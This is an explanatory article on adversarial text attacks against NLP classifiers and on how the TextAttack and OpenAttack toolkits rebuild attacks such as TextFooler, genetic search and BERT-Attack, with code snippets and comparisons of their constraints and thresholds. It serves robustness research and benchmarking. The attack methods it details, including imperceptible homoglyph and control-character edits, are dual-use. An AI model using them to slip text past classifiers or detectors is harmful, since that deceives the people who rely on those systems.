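# Modular text-attack toolkits and the controlled comparison of search methods

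## What is a text attack, and why were early results hard to compare?

A text attack rewords an input so that a language-processing model gives a wrong answer, even though a human reader would think the meaning hadn't changed. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a model is, and sometimes to produce extra training data that might make it more robust. Before 2020, nearly every attack had its own code and test conditions, so published success rates were very hard to compare. That year, two groups released the toolkits TextAttack and OpenAttack, which rebuild published attacks from interchangeable parts so that researchers can change one part and keep the rest the same.

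The usual target of a text attack is a text classifier, a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. It computes a probability for each label and predicts the most probable one. A sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), such a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with a probability of 99%. The TextFooler attack then replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier wrongly rated the new sentence negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

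The reworded sentence is an adversarial example. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019), which introduced TextFooler, defines one by two conditions. If F is the victim model (the model under attack), x the original text and x′ the changed one, then F(x′) must differ from F(x), and the similarity Sim(x, x′) must be at least some threshold ε. A single call to the model shows whether the label has changed. Similarity is much harder to determine, because somebody has to choose both the function Sim and the value of ε.

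### Why every attack needs its own rules

Research on adversarial examples began mostly with images, where the similarity condition is easier to handle. An attacker can change every pixel slightly without a person noticing, so a numerical limit on the size of the change is a reasonable stand-in for "looks the same".

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that readers can perceive every edit to a text, unlike small changes to pixels, and that replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole document. Applying the pixel method to word embeddings (vectors that represent words as points in a continuous space) doesn't solve the problem, because moving every word to a close neighbour tends to produce badly formed sentences. Some edits also change the correct answer. If an attacker turns "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad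 movie", a classifier that switches to negative has made no mistake.

Whoever designs an attack must state the rules for which changes it allows. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort these rules into four families and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a rule on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks a rule on grammar. Heavy misspelling breaks a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make a reader suspect tampering. The rules that matter depend on the attacker's purpose. A student trying to slip a plagiarised paper past a detector needs correct grammar, while people who share an illegal PDF may not care that it looks altered.

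### Access, level of change, success and cost

Attacks differ in how much access they need to the victim model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can use gradients to calculate how a small change in the input would affect the model's error. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits texts and gets back the predicted label and its probability, while in a decision-only attack only the label comes back. Both are black-box attacks. An attacker with no access to the victim can build adversarial examples against another model and hope that they transfer. Most of the attacks discussed below need scores.

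Text attacks can change an input at the level of characters, words or sentences. Misspelling "heart" as "herat" is a character-level change, and swapping "perfect" for "spotless" is a word-level one. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the whole input or add a distracting sentence to it. The later comparisons mostly involve word-level attacks.

Nearly all of this work measures an attack by its success rate or by the victim model's accuracy after the attack. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a valid change that fools the model. A reader can usually convert one measurement into the other. For example, Jin and colleagues cut one classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack broke 74.5 of every 86.0 correct predictions, a success rate of 86.6%. Success rates may still be hard to compare because attacks can have different goals. For sentence pairs,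 Alzantot and colleagues counted a success only when the model moved from "entailment" to "contradiction" or back, which is a stricter requirement than producing any wrong label.

The other measurement is the number of queries (calls to the victim model) per input. It is a proxy for running time, and it matters in practice because an attacker who sends thousands of near-identical texts to a commercial service is slow and easy to notice. Against the same type of model, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a sentence of about 20 words and 1,134 for a full movie review.

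### The datasets and the victim models

Five datasets appear again and again:

- **MR** (Movie Review) contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long, labelled positive or negative.
- **SST-2** (the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank) sets the same task on sentences of about 17 words.
- **Yelp** contains whole customer reviews, about 150 words long. One or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive.
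- **IMDB** contains whole film reviews of more than 200 words.
- **SNLI** (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains pairs of short sentences. The model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Attacks usually change only the second sentence, which has about eight words.

Length matters a good deal here, since a long review offers many words to change and an eight-word sentence very few.

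The victim is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network) or BERT. An LSTM processes a text word by word, keeping a running summary; a BiLSTM does this in both directions. BERT is a larger network that Google first trained to fill in missing words in a huge body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it for a task such as sentiment classification. The common version has 110 million parameters. Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models, including BERT, were generally harder to attack.

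### The attacks of 2017 to 2020

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to choose which single character to change. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the model's classification of a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". A word-level version required the original and replacement words to have very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it excluded common function words. With one or two replacements per sentence, it produced 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the SST test sentences that the model had classified correctly. Later attacks had higher success rates, and this low figure got less attention than it deserved.

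A month later, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug. The attack uses only the model's scores to estimate which words matter most to the prediction, then misspells them so that a word-based model treats them as unknown. With up to 30 character edits per text, it cut an LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% across eight datasets.

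Alzantot and colleagues extended black-box attacks to synonym substitution in April 2018. Their genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts, combines the more successful ones and mutates the results. They reported success rates of 97% on IMDB and 70% on SNLI.

Three more word-level attacks followed in 2019. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. TextFooler takes them from counter-fitted embeddings, word vectors that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Both attacks rank the input's words by importance and replace them in that order. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead used particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate texts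 moves toward the best ones found so far. It also took substitutes from a new source, the hand-annotated dictionary HowNet, choosing words that share the same basic units of meaning.

In April 2020 two groups independently used BERT to generate replacement words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to find others that fit the gap; it can also insert new words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in place while BERT generates substitutes, on the theory that they will then stay closer to it in meaning.

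### One dataset name, five experiments

Most of these groups published code, but each wrote its own. As Morris and colleagues complained when they released TextAttack, the experiments also used different data samples and victim models, and papers left out small details needed to repeat the work. On IMDB, for example, the set-ups differed widely.

| Attack | Victim models | Texts labelled "IMDB" | Main rules for a valid change | Reported result |
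|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, Alzantot and colleagues | LSTM | 1,000 reviews, cut to 100 words | Close in counter-fitted embeddings; language-model check; at most 20% of words | 97.0% success |
| TextFooler, Jin and colleagues | CNN, LSTM, BERT | 1,000 reviews, average 215 words | Close in counter-fitted embeddings; same part of speech; similar sentence vector | 99.7% success (LSTM) |
| Particle swarm, Zang and colleagues | BiLSTM, BERT | 1,000 reviews of 10 to 100 words | Shared HowNet meaning; same part of speech; at most 25% of words | 100% success (BiLSTM) |
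| BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan | CNN, LSTM, BERT | 100 sentences, average 18 words | BERT suggestions; similar sentence vector; insertions allowed | BERT accuracy from 85% to 16% |
| BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues | BERT, LSTM | 1,000 reviews, average 215 words | BERT suggestions; no antonyms; similar sentence vector | BERT accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% |

(A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a simpler classifier that looks for short word patterns. A sentence vector is a numerical summary of a sentence's meaning, which these authors computed with a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder.)

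The "IMDB" in the BAE row is a small collection of single sentences, not the usual dataset of full reviews, so BAE's result has no direct counterpart in the other rows.

Results were still hard to compare when researchers reran an older attack as a baseline. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5%, but in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments it left BERT with 30.7% on the same dataset. The success rates were therefore about 87% and 64% for nominally the same attack on the same type of model. Garg and Ramakrishnan's stricter similarity threshold of 0.8 may explain part of the gap. In another comparison, Li and colleagues tested the genetic attack on only 50 IMDB reviews but their own method on 1,000.

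Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler directly with the genetic attack, and TextFooler had the higher success rate on both IMDB (99.7% to 97.0%) and SNLI (95.8% to 70.0%). They described this as a comparison on the same dataset and target model. But the genetic attack's success rates and percentages of changed words match the numbers that Alzantot and colleagues had published the year before for their own models. Alzantot and colleagues' SNLI model was a simple network that adds up word vectors, whereas Jin and colleagues name InferSent as the SNLI victim. It looks very much as if Jin and colleagues copied the old numbers.

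### Better search or looser rules?

Using the same data and victim for every attack would remove much of this confusion, but it would not separate the effect of an attack's search method, which decides what to try next, from that of its set of allowed changes, which determines what there is to try. A more permissive set contains more texts that might fool the model, so even a mediocre search is more likely to find one. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) observe in *Searching for a Search Method* that researchers who proposed a new search method often altered the allowed changes at the same time. TextFooler, for example, screens candidates with sentence vectors, while the genetic attack uses a language model. Yoo and colleagues also cite a more severe case from 2019, in which researchers claimed their sampling-based attack beat the genetic attack, though theirs had no constraint to preserve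 meaning.

A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Let r(s, a) be the success rate of search method s with allowed changes a. An older attack uses s₁ and a₁, and a new one uses s₂ and a₂. The gain from old to new then splits into two parts:

r(s₂, a₂) − r(s₁, a₁) = [r(s₂, a₂) − r(s₁, a₂)] + [r(s₁, a₂) − r(s₁, a₁)]

The first bracket is the contribution of the search method, and the second is the contribution of the allowed changes. A paper that reports results only for the two finished attacks gives only the sum of these contributions. Separating them requires running the old search with the new set of allowed changes to measure r(s₁, a₂).

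Zang and colleagues were among the few who ran such combinations. Against a BiLSTM on SST-2, PWWS-style greedy search with WordNet synonyms succeeded 73.3% of the time, greedy search with HowNet substitutes 87.7%, and particle swarm search with HowNet substitutes 93.8%. The new substitutes, about eleven per word instead of three, therefore accounted for 14.4 points of the 20.5-point gain, and the new search accounted for the other 6.1. Yoo and colleagues credit both this work and PWWS with consistent comparisons, but note that each covered only a handful of search methods. For most pairs of attacks, nobody had run the missing combination, so a higher success rate could mean a better search, looser rules, or a worse search outweighed by much looser rules.

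## How does TextAttack build an attack from four parts?

TextAttack, a Python package from researchers at the University of Virginia and MIT, divides every attack into four parts. The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation generates possible changes, and the constraints reject those that break a rule. The search method selects which of the remaining texts to try, and in what order. Because the search method is separate from the other parts, a researcher can run an old search method under a new attack's rules. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks in this form and called them attack recipes.

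### The scheme in symbols

As before, F is the victim model, x is the original text, and x′ is a perturbation, or changed version, of x. Let y be the correct label of x. The goal function G(F, x′) is true if x′ achieves the attacker's aim. In untargeted classification, the usual case, any wrong label counts, so G(F, x′) is true when F's most probable label for x′ is not y.

The search method also needs a measure of how close a failed attempt came. The goal function therefore returns a score, which Yoo and colleagues define as

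score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where F_y(x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. In the earlier example, "Perfect performance by the actor" has a score of 0.01, and the version with "spotless" has a score close to 1. With two possible labels, an attack succeeds as soon as the score passes 0.5. With three labels, a high score may not be enough. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 0.60 but the prediction is still right.

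Both the test and the score assume that y is still the correct label for x′. Nothing in the goal function checks this, so the constraints have to. Each constraint C_j compares two texts and returns true or false. With a transformation T and m constraints, the search space is

S(x) = { T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) is true for every j from 1 to m }

and the search method looks for an x′ in S(x) that makes G(F, x′) true. Here T(x) stands for any text that the transformation can produce, including texts with several replaced words. The software usually builds these one replacement at a time, by applying the transformation again to a text it has already changed.

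The transformation and the constraints together determine the allowed changes (*a* in the earlier notation), and some restrictions can go in either part. TextAttack's HowNet transformation proposes only words with the same part of speech as the original, while TextFooler's transformation proposes words of any part of speech and a separate constraint removes the mismatches. An attack with few constraints therefore isn't necessarily permissive.

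### What each part can be

Goal functions define success in different ways. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. Input reduction deletes as many words as possible without changing the prediction. For translation models, the goal may be an output that shares no words with the original translation, or one with the lowest possible BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation). TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* now also lists a goal for models that find names in a text, which is to lower their confidence in names of a chosen type. The goal function also enforces the query budget, since every call to the victim passes through it. The budget is unlimited by default.

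Some transformations replace a word with a synonym from counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet or HowNet, or with a word that BERT predicts. Others misspell words by deleting, inserting or swapping characters, or by replacing them, sometimes with lookalike characters called homoglyphs. All of these suit black-box attacks, but HotFlip's transformation needs gradients, so any attack that uses it is white-box.

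Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four classes:

- **Pre-transformation** constraints limit which words the attack may touch. They can protect stopwords (common function words such as "the"), very short words, words that the attack has already changed, or the first sentence of an SNLI pair.
- **Overlap** constraints limit how far the new text may differ on the surface, for example by capping the number of character edits or the percentage of changed words.
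- **Grammaticality** constraints may require a replacement to have the same part of speech, limit the number of new errors that a grammar checker finds, or reject words that a language model considers unlikely in context.
- **Semantics** constraints set a minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new words, or between those of the old and new texts.

The software applies the pre-transformation constraints first so that it doesn't generate texts it would then discard. No constraint class covers the requirement that readers not suspect tampering, which is much harder to test automatically.

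A constraint tests a proxy for the property that matters, and the proxy can fail badly. On the package's web page, Morris and colleagues show output from a tool that reuses these parts to produce extra training data. The tool accepts only replacements with a word-vector similarity of at least 0.8, yet one of its results for "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was "What I notable create, I do not understand".

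The original search methods were greedy search, greedy search with word importance ranking, beam search, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization. Greedy search takes the best available change at each step. Word importance ranking fixes in advance the order in which greedy search changes the words. Beam search keeps several partial solutions, while the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization work on a population of texts.

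The 16 recipes of 2020 combine these parts as follows. All of them also protect stopwords and forbid changing the same word twice.

| Recipe | Transformation | Other main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| alzantot, faster-alzantot | Counter-fitted synonyms | Share of words changed; word distance; language model | Genetic |
| iga | Counter-fitted synonyms | Share of words changed; word distance | Genetic |
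| kuleshov | Counter-fitted synonyms | Share of words changed; text similarity; language model | Greedy |
| textfooler | Counter-fitted synonyms | Word similarity; part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy with ranking |
| seq2sick | Counter-fitted synonyms | Character edits | Greedy with ranking |
| pwws | WordNet synonyms | None | Greedy with ranking |
| pso | HowNet substitutes | None | Particle swarm |
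| bae | BERT predictions | Part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy with ranking |
| bert-attack | BERT predictions | Share of words changed; sentence similarity | Greedy with ranking |
| hotflip | Words chosen by gradient | Word similarity; part of speech; at most two words | Beam search |
| deepwordbug | Misspellings | At most 30 character edits | Greedy with ranking |
| textbugger | Misspellings and synonyms | Sentence similarity | Greedy with ranking |
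| pruthi | Typing errors | Minimum word length; number of words changed | Greedy |
| morpheus | Other inflections of a word | None | Greedy |
| input-reduction | Word deletion | None | Greedy with ranking |

Half of the 16 recipes use greedy search with ranking, and six take their substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings. The constraints vary much more. The particle swarm recipe even omits a limit set by Zang and colleagues, who let their attack change at most 25% of the words.

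### One attack from start to finish

TextAttack's *Attack API Reference* gives a short example in Python. The victim is a BERT classifier trained on IMDB, and the input is the positive sentence "I really enjoyed the new movie that came out last month." Once the model and goal function are ready, a single call is enough to build the same attack:

```python
attack = textattack.Attack(
    goal_function=goal_function,
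    search_method=GreedyWordSwapWIR(wir_method="delete"),
    transformation=WordSwapEmbedding(max_candidates=50),
    constraints=[WordEmbeddingDistance(min_cos_sim=0.9),
                 StopwordModification(), RepeatModification()])
```

In TextAttack's source code, creating an attack raises an error if the search method can't work with the transformation, so not every combination of parts is possible. If they are compatible, TextAttack gives the search method access to two main functions, one that returns the valid perturbations of a text and one that returns scores for a list of texts.

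The attack then runs in these steps:

1. The goal function queries the victim with the unchanged sentence. If the prediction is already wrong, the software records the input as skipped and does not attack it.
2. The search method ranks the eligible words by how much the score changes when it deletes each one. Suppose "enjoyed" comes first.
3. The search method requests perturbations at that position. The transformation generates up to 50 texts, each with a different neighbour of "enjoyed" in its place.
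4. The software passes these texts through the constraints in turn. Each constraint tests only the texts that passed the previous one, and the search method receives only those that passed them all.
5. The goal function queries the victim with the survivors and returns their scores.
6. If any of them changes the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the search method keeps the best-scoring text, provided it improves on the current one, and goes on to the next word.

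The attack fails if the search runs out of words or reaches the query budget. Other search methods differ in steps 2 and 6 but use the same two functions, so a researcher can replace the search method without rewriting the rules.

TextAttack can also run an attack with no constraints on meaning. One of its tutorials builds a transformation that replaces any word with "banana", and the only constraints protect stopwords and words already changed. Greedy search with this transformation fooled a BERT news classifier on 8 of 10 articles, using an average of 934 queries and changing 19% of the words. In a story about stolen bank cards, the phrase "dedicated banana fraud unit" was enough to change the prediction from "Sci/Tech" to "World". An 80% success rate would look respectable in a results table, so it helps to read an attack's constraints first.

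### Storing the text and reusing results

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into words or pieces of words and converts them to numbers. Many earlier attacks discarded the original text after this step and edited the pieces, which damaged capitalization and word boundaries. In an example from Morris and colleagues, an attack turned "aren't" into "aren'too" by replacing a fragment with a whole word.

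TextAttack stores each input in an object called AttackedText, which holds the original string and its division into words. When a transformation replaces the fifth word, for example, the object rebuilds the sentence with its punctuation and capitals. All parts of the toolkit use the same division, so the fifth word is the same word for each of them. For inputs with two sentences, the object also records which words belong to which sentence, so an attack on SNLI can leave the first sentence unchanged.

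TextAttack does not handle the victim model's tokenizer directly. In a separate paper on the toolkit's design, Morris and colleagues explain that they first tried to detect each model's format automatically but kept finding exceptions. They switched to a wrapper, a small piece of code that takes a list of strings and returns a list of predictions. Anyone who can write that function can attack a model from any software library.

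A search often returns to a text it has already tried, especially if it keeps a population of similar texts. To avoid repeating work, TextAttack caches the victim's output for each text and whether the text passed the constraints, then looks these up when the search reaches that text again. By default, it can hold about a million model outputs. It clears the cache after each input, so caching only saves work within a single attack.

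The cache can answer most of an attack's queries. In the design paper, the developers attacked BERT on 100 SST-2 sentences. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per sentence, of which the cache answered 736, leaving 293 for the model. The particle swarm attack made 3,745, of which the cache answered 3,080. In their original paper, Morris and colleagues report that caching alone made the genetic algorithm five times faster. Based on the SST-2 figures, fewer model calls would explain a speedup of about 3.5 times, and the stored constraint results may explain the rest.

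Query counts are an imperfect measure of how much computation an attack uses. The count of 1,029 includes requests that never reached the model, so it overstates the number the model processed by a factor of 3.5. If the toolkit's other query counts also include such requests, they overstate the computation that population-based methods use. However, the count leaves out the time spent checking constraints, some of which run large models of their own. For example, TextAttack's code for the genetic recipe opens with a warning that its language model is very slow.

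### TextFooler and the genetic attack as recipes

The recipes below describe the two attacks that Jin and colleagues compared. The settings come from the source code for TextAttack's TextFooler and genetic recipes.

| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | 8 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings |
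| Constraint on words | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech, or a noun for a verb | Distance of at most 0.5 |
| Constraint on context | Sentence-vector similarity of at least 0.841 | Among the 4 candidates that a language model ranks highest at that position |
| Limit on changes | None | 20% of words |
| Search method | Greedy, ranking words by deletion | Genetic, 60 texts for up to 20 rounds |

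Both recipes protect stopwords, words already changed and the first sentence of an SNLI pair. Otherwise they differ in nearly every row, and any of those differences could explain a gap between their success rates.

Both recipes differ from their original papers. Jin and colleagues reported a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers set 0.5 after studying the released code and running tests. The genetic recipe accepts any wrong label, which makes its task on SNLI easier than the one Alzantot and colleagues set.

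To separate the search from the rules, a researcher can keep everything in the TextFooler column except the last row. In code, this means replacing the line that creates the search method:

```python
search_method = AlzantotGeneticAlgorithm(
    pop_size=60, max_iters=20, post_crossover_check=True)
```

Running the genetic search under TextFooler's rules gives the missing success rate, r(s₁, a₂). The transformation sets the number of candidate words, so the genetic search now chooses among up to 50 neighbours for each word instead of 8 and will probably make more queries. The opposite exchange runs TextFooler's search under the genetic attack's rules.

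The last setting in that line, `post_crossover_check`, controls whether the search checks texts produced by crossover against the attack's rules. Crossover is how a genetic algorithm combines words from two parent texts, and the child may break a rule that both parents obey. For example, the genetic attack may change at most 20% of the words, or four words in a 20-word sentence. If each parent has changed a different four words, their child could inherit all eight changes. The genetic recipe, like the original attack, doesn't check the children (it sets `post_crossover_check` to `False`), so its search can leave the search space. Yoo and colleagues added the check to both the genetic and the particle swarm methods so that the methods they compared followed the same rules.

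TextFooler's sentence constraint compares each new text with the version just before the latest change, while the formal definition of S(x) compares it with the original. Several small changes can therefore add up to a larger one than the threshold seems to allow. Whether a text is valid may also depend on the order of the changes, so two search methods with identical settings may not have exactly the same texts available. A researcher can avoid both problems by setting `compare_against_original` to `True`.

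### One label, very different thresholds

Comparing attacks also requires checking the thresholds of their constraints, because constraints with the same name can differ in strictness. BAE and BERT-Attack both take their replacement words from BERT and use greedy search with ranking. TextAttack's recipe tables also list the same constraint for both, "USE sentence encoding cosine similarity" (USE is the Universal Sentence Encoder). But the minimum similarity is about 0.936 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-Attack.

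The cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Some recipes use angular similarity instead, which is 1 minus the angle divided by π. Converting every threshold to the largest permitted angle puts them on one scale:

| Recipe | Minimum similarity | Largest angle | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.936, cosine | 21° | 15 words around the change |
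| TextFooler | 0.841, angular | 29° | 15 words around the change |
| TextBugger | 0.8, angular | 36° | Whole text |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2, cosine | 78° | Whole text |

BERT-Attack's limit is close to a right angle, so it will reject very few changes. The difference in strictness is even larger than the difference in angle, because one new word affects the vector of a 15-word window much more than that of a 200-word review. BAE and TextFooler are more lenient in one respect, since they skip the check for texts shorter than 15 words. SST-2 sentences average about 17 words, so many of them are probably not checked.

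TextAttack's developers asked BERT-Attack's creators about their threshold and learned that it varied by dataset, from 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and from 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. TextAttack's recipe needs a single value that works on any dataset, and the developers judged 0.2 the fairest. On IMDB, this makes the recipe considerably looser than the original attack.

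BAE's figure has a stranger history. Garg and Ramakrishnan set a threshold of 0.8, but they built on TextFooler's code, which forgot to divide the angle by π. It calculated similarity as 1 minus the angle in radians, so 0.8 allowed an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11°. The comments in TextAttack's BAE recipe give the correction as

1 − (1 − 0.8)/π = 1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936

which is the right conversion for angular similarity. The recipe then applies 0.936 to cosine similarity, where it allows 21°. This looks like a mistake, and it makes the recipe's threshold looser than the one in the original code. The recipe is stricter in another way, because it compares each text with the original input, while Garg and Ramakrishnan's code compared it with the text before the latest change.

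The tables are also incomplete. BAE's entry omits the recipe's part-of-speech check, which BERT-Attack's recipe doesn't have. The rules of the two recipes differ in at least three ways, so the way they use BERT may not be the only reason their success rates differ.

### The warning against comparing recipes, and the toolkit in 2026

TextAttack's developers advise users not to compare unmodified attack recipes directly, because the published attacks used different constraints and thresholds. On the same page, they promote the toolkit as the first standardized setting in which researchers can compare these attacks. Both statements are fair. The toolkit standardizes the victim models, the data and the code, but each recipe has its own search space, so users must keep the search space fixed themselves.

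The documentation now counts 24 recipes, eight more than in 2020:

- **a2t** is a fast attack for use in adversarial training, which trains a model on attack examples.
- **checklist** expands or contracts phrases such as "isn't" and changes names, numbers and places.
- **clare** uses a language model to replace words, insert new ones or merge neighbouring ones.
- **leap** pairs WordNet synonyms with a variant of particle swarm search.
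- **bad-characters** adds invisible characters, homoglyphs or control characters that delete or reorder text.
- Three more recipes attack French, Spanish and Chinese classifiers.

Bad-characters departs furthest from the 2020 design. It can attack classifiers, translation models and named-entity recognition models, and it adds a population-based search method, differential evolution. The recipe table lists no constraints for it, but its edits are meant to be imperceptible to readers.

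The current release of TextAttack is 0.3.11, whose files the Python package index verified on August 14, 2026. Morris and colleagues still describe the software as "alpha". The package page for this release includes the recipes leap and bad-characters. Both are probably new, because the notes on TextAttack's *Releases* page, which stop at version 0.3.10, mention neither. Version 0.2.15 added clare, and version 0.3.4 added a2t. Version 0.3.10 added a tool that rewords prompts for large language models and collects their answers, but the recipes still mainly target classifiers.

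Some updates changed the attacks. Version 0.2.15 fixed an error that made the BERT-based transformation try the least probable words first, and another that made the reported average number of queries too low. Version 0.3.7 changed the faster genetic recipe to match its paper. Most recently, according to TextAttack's newer documentation, the developers cut the number of candidates per word in the BERT-Attack recipe from 48 to 8 because the attack was too slow. Results that two papers report for "bert-attack" may therefore come from very different search spaces, and readers can't check this unless the papers give the version number and settings.

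## How does OpenAttack differ, and do the toolkits reproduce published results?

OpenAttack comes from a Tsinghua University group that includes several of the people behind the particle swarm attack. Like TextAttack, it is a modular Python package that reimplements published attacks, but it doesn't divide an attack into the same four parts. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, describe seven modules, none of which is a search method.

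### Seven modules around a free-form attack

| Module | What it does | Closest equivalent in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextProcessor | Splits text into words, finds their base forms, recognizes names, parses sentences | AttackedText |
| Victim | Wraps the model and returns its label, probabilities or gradients | Model wrapper |
| Attacker | Holds the attacks, each with its own search | Search method, plus any rules in the attack's code |
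| AttackAssist | Supplies substitute words and characters, and paraphrases made by translating a text and translating it back | Transformation |
| Metric | Measures similarity, fluency, grammar and the amount of change | Constraints |
| AttackEval | Runs an attack on a dataset and reports its success, quality and cost | None of the four parts |
| DataManager | Downloads and loads word lists and models | None of the four parts |

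AttackEval passes each text to an attacker, which returns either a changed text that fools the victim model or nothing. Zeng and colleagues thought that sentence-level attacks differed too much from word-level ones to share a framework like TextAttack's, so they standardized the steps around the attack and let whoever writes the attacker decide how it works internally.

Most of the measurements in Metric can be used either to constrain an attack while it runs or to report on quality afterwards. A similarity threshold applied during the attack prevents a badly distorted text from counting as a success. If similarity is only reported afterwards, the text still counts and only lowers the average similarity score.

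### Can a user exchange the search alone?

In TextAttack, a user can replace the search method by changing one line. In OpenAttack, it usually means writing a new attacker or editing an old one. The code for OpenAttack's genetic attack, for example, puts the whole procedure in one class:

1. It looks up substitutes for every word that isn't on a protected list.
2. It makes 20 altered copies of the text. For each copy it picks one word at random, favouring words with many substitutes, tries them all and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label.
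3. It queries the victim with all 20 copies and stops if the best one changes the label.
4. Otherwise it keeps the best copy and creates 19 children, taking each word at random from one of two parents. Copies with higher scores have a better chance of becoming parents.
5. It alters one more word in each child, as in step 2, and goes back to step 3, for up to 20 rounds.

A user can change the source of substitutes, the tokenizer, the protected words, the population size and the number of rounds. The class has no setting for a different search method or for extra constraints. It also omits the language-model check and the limit on changed words that Alzantot and colleagues used.

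OpenAttack's *Attackers API* lists similar settings for several other word-level attacks. This makes one kind of experiment easy, which is to keep an attack's search and change its substitutes. A user can also get close to a comparison of search methods by giving several attackers the same substitutes:

```python
attackers = [oa.attackers.GeneticAttacker(substitute=words),
             oa.attackers.PSOAttacker(substitute=words),
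             oa.attackers.PWWSAttacker(substitute=words)]
```

But the allowed changes may still differ, because each attacker can have extra rules in its own code. For example, OpenAttack's TextFooler applies a sentence-similarity threshold, but its genetic attack doesn't. Anyone who wants a fair comparison has to read every attacker's code. TextAttack's separate constraints avoid this problem, and Yoo and colleagues relied on them for their benchmark of search methods.

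The freedom does have a benefit. Of OpenAttack's 15 attacks, TextAttack lacked six at the time:

- **SEA** applies general paraphrasing rules.
- **SCPN** paraphrases a sentence to fit a grammatical template.
- **GAN** generates a new sentence with a neural network.
- **FD** uses gradients to choose substitute words.
- **UAT** adds the same few trigger words to every input.
- **VIPER** replaces characters with lookalikes.

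### How far do the four parts reach?

The best evidence that the four-part scheme applies to many attacks is a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. It uses the scheme to organize the literature on attacks that repeatedly change individual tokens, such as words or characters, while keeping the text's rough structure. Earlier surveys had sorted whole attacks by level, goal or access. Roth and colleagues objected that many attacks differ in only one component, so a trivial modification could move an attack into another category. They sorted the components instead, and found six sources of replacement tokens and seven ways to search.

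Roth and colleagues' scheme covers attacks that TextAttack didn't include. They classify VIPER, which changes each character with a fixed probability, as an "all at once" search, and FD also appears in their tables. The absence of VIPER and FD from TextAttack is therefore little evidence of limits in its framework.

The categories don't fit every case. One of the survey's four groups of constraints covers measures that improve an attack's performance, including adding tokens to the list of substitutes. A constraint in TextAttack can only reject texts, so it couldn't add tokens.

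Roth and colleagues believe the scheme applies to other classes of attack too, but their survey covers only token modification. Zeng and colleagues slightly overstate its limits when they call it naturally unsuitable for sentence-level attacks. A transformation may return any text, and TextAttack's documentation lists paraphrase as a broad class of transformation. SCPN would fit the definition easily. Its transformation would produce one paraphrase for each of its ten default templates, and its search would try them all.

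Most of the other search methods would be useless with sentence-level paraphrasing. Word importance ranking needs individual words to rank, and TextAttack's genetic search is designed for word substitutions. Two paraphrases may not even have the same number of words, so the genetic search can't create a child by taking the fifth word from one or the other. A sentence-level attack can therefore have four parts that can't usefully be swapped for others.

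Universal attacks are also awkward because the search space S(x) belongs to a single input x, while UAT searches for trigger words that work across a whole dataset. By default, OpenAttack's version looks for three words, makes up to five passes through the data and uses a beam width of five. Attacking a new text then only requires adding the triggers, so UAT's query count per text leaves out nearly all of the search.

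An attacker can also train a model to write adversarial examples directly. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a paraphrasing model with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward for lowering the victim's confidence in the correct label, but only if the paraphrase passed every constraint. To attack a new text, the trained model writes 48 paraphrases, and the attack succeeds if at least one is valid and fools the victim. This approach keeps the goal function and constraints of the four-part scheme, but a single trained model replaces the transformation and search method.

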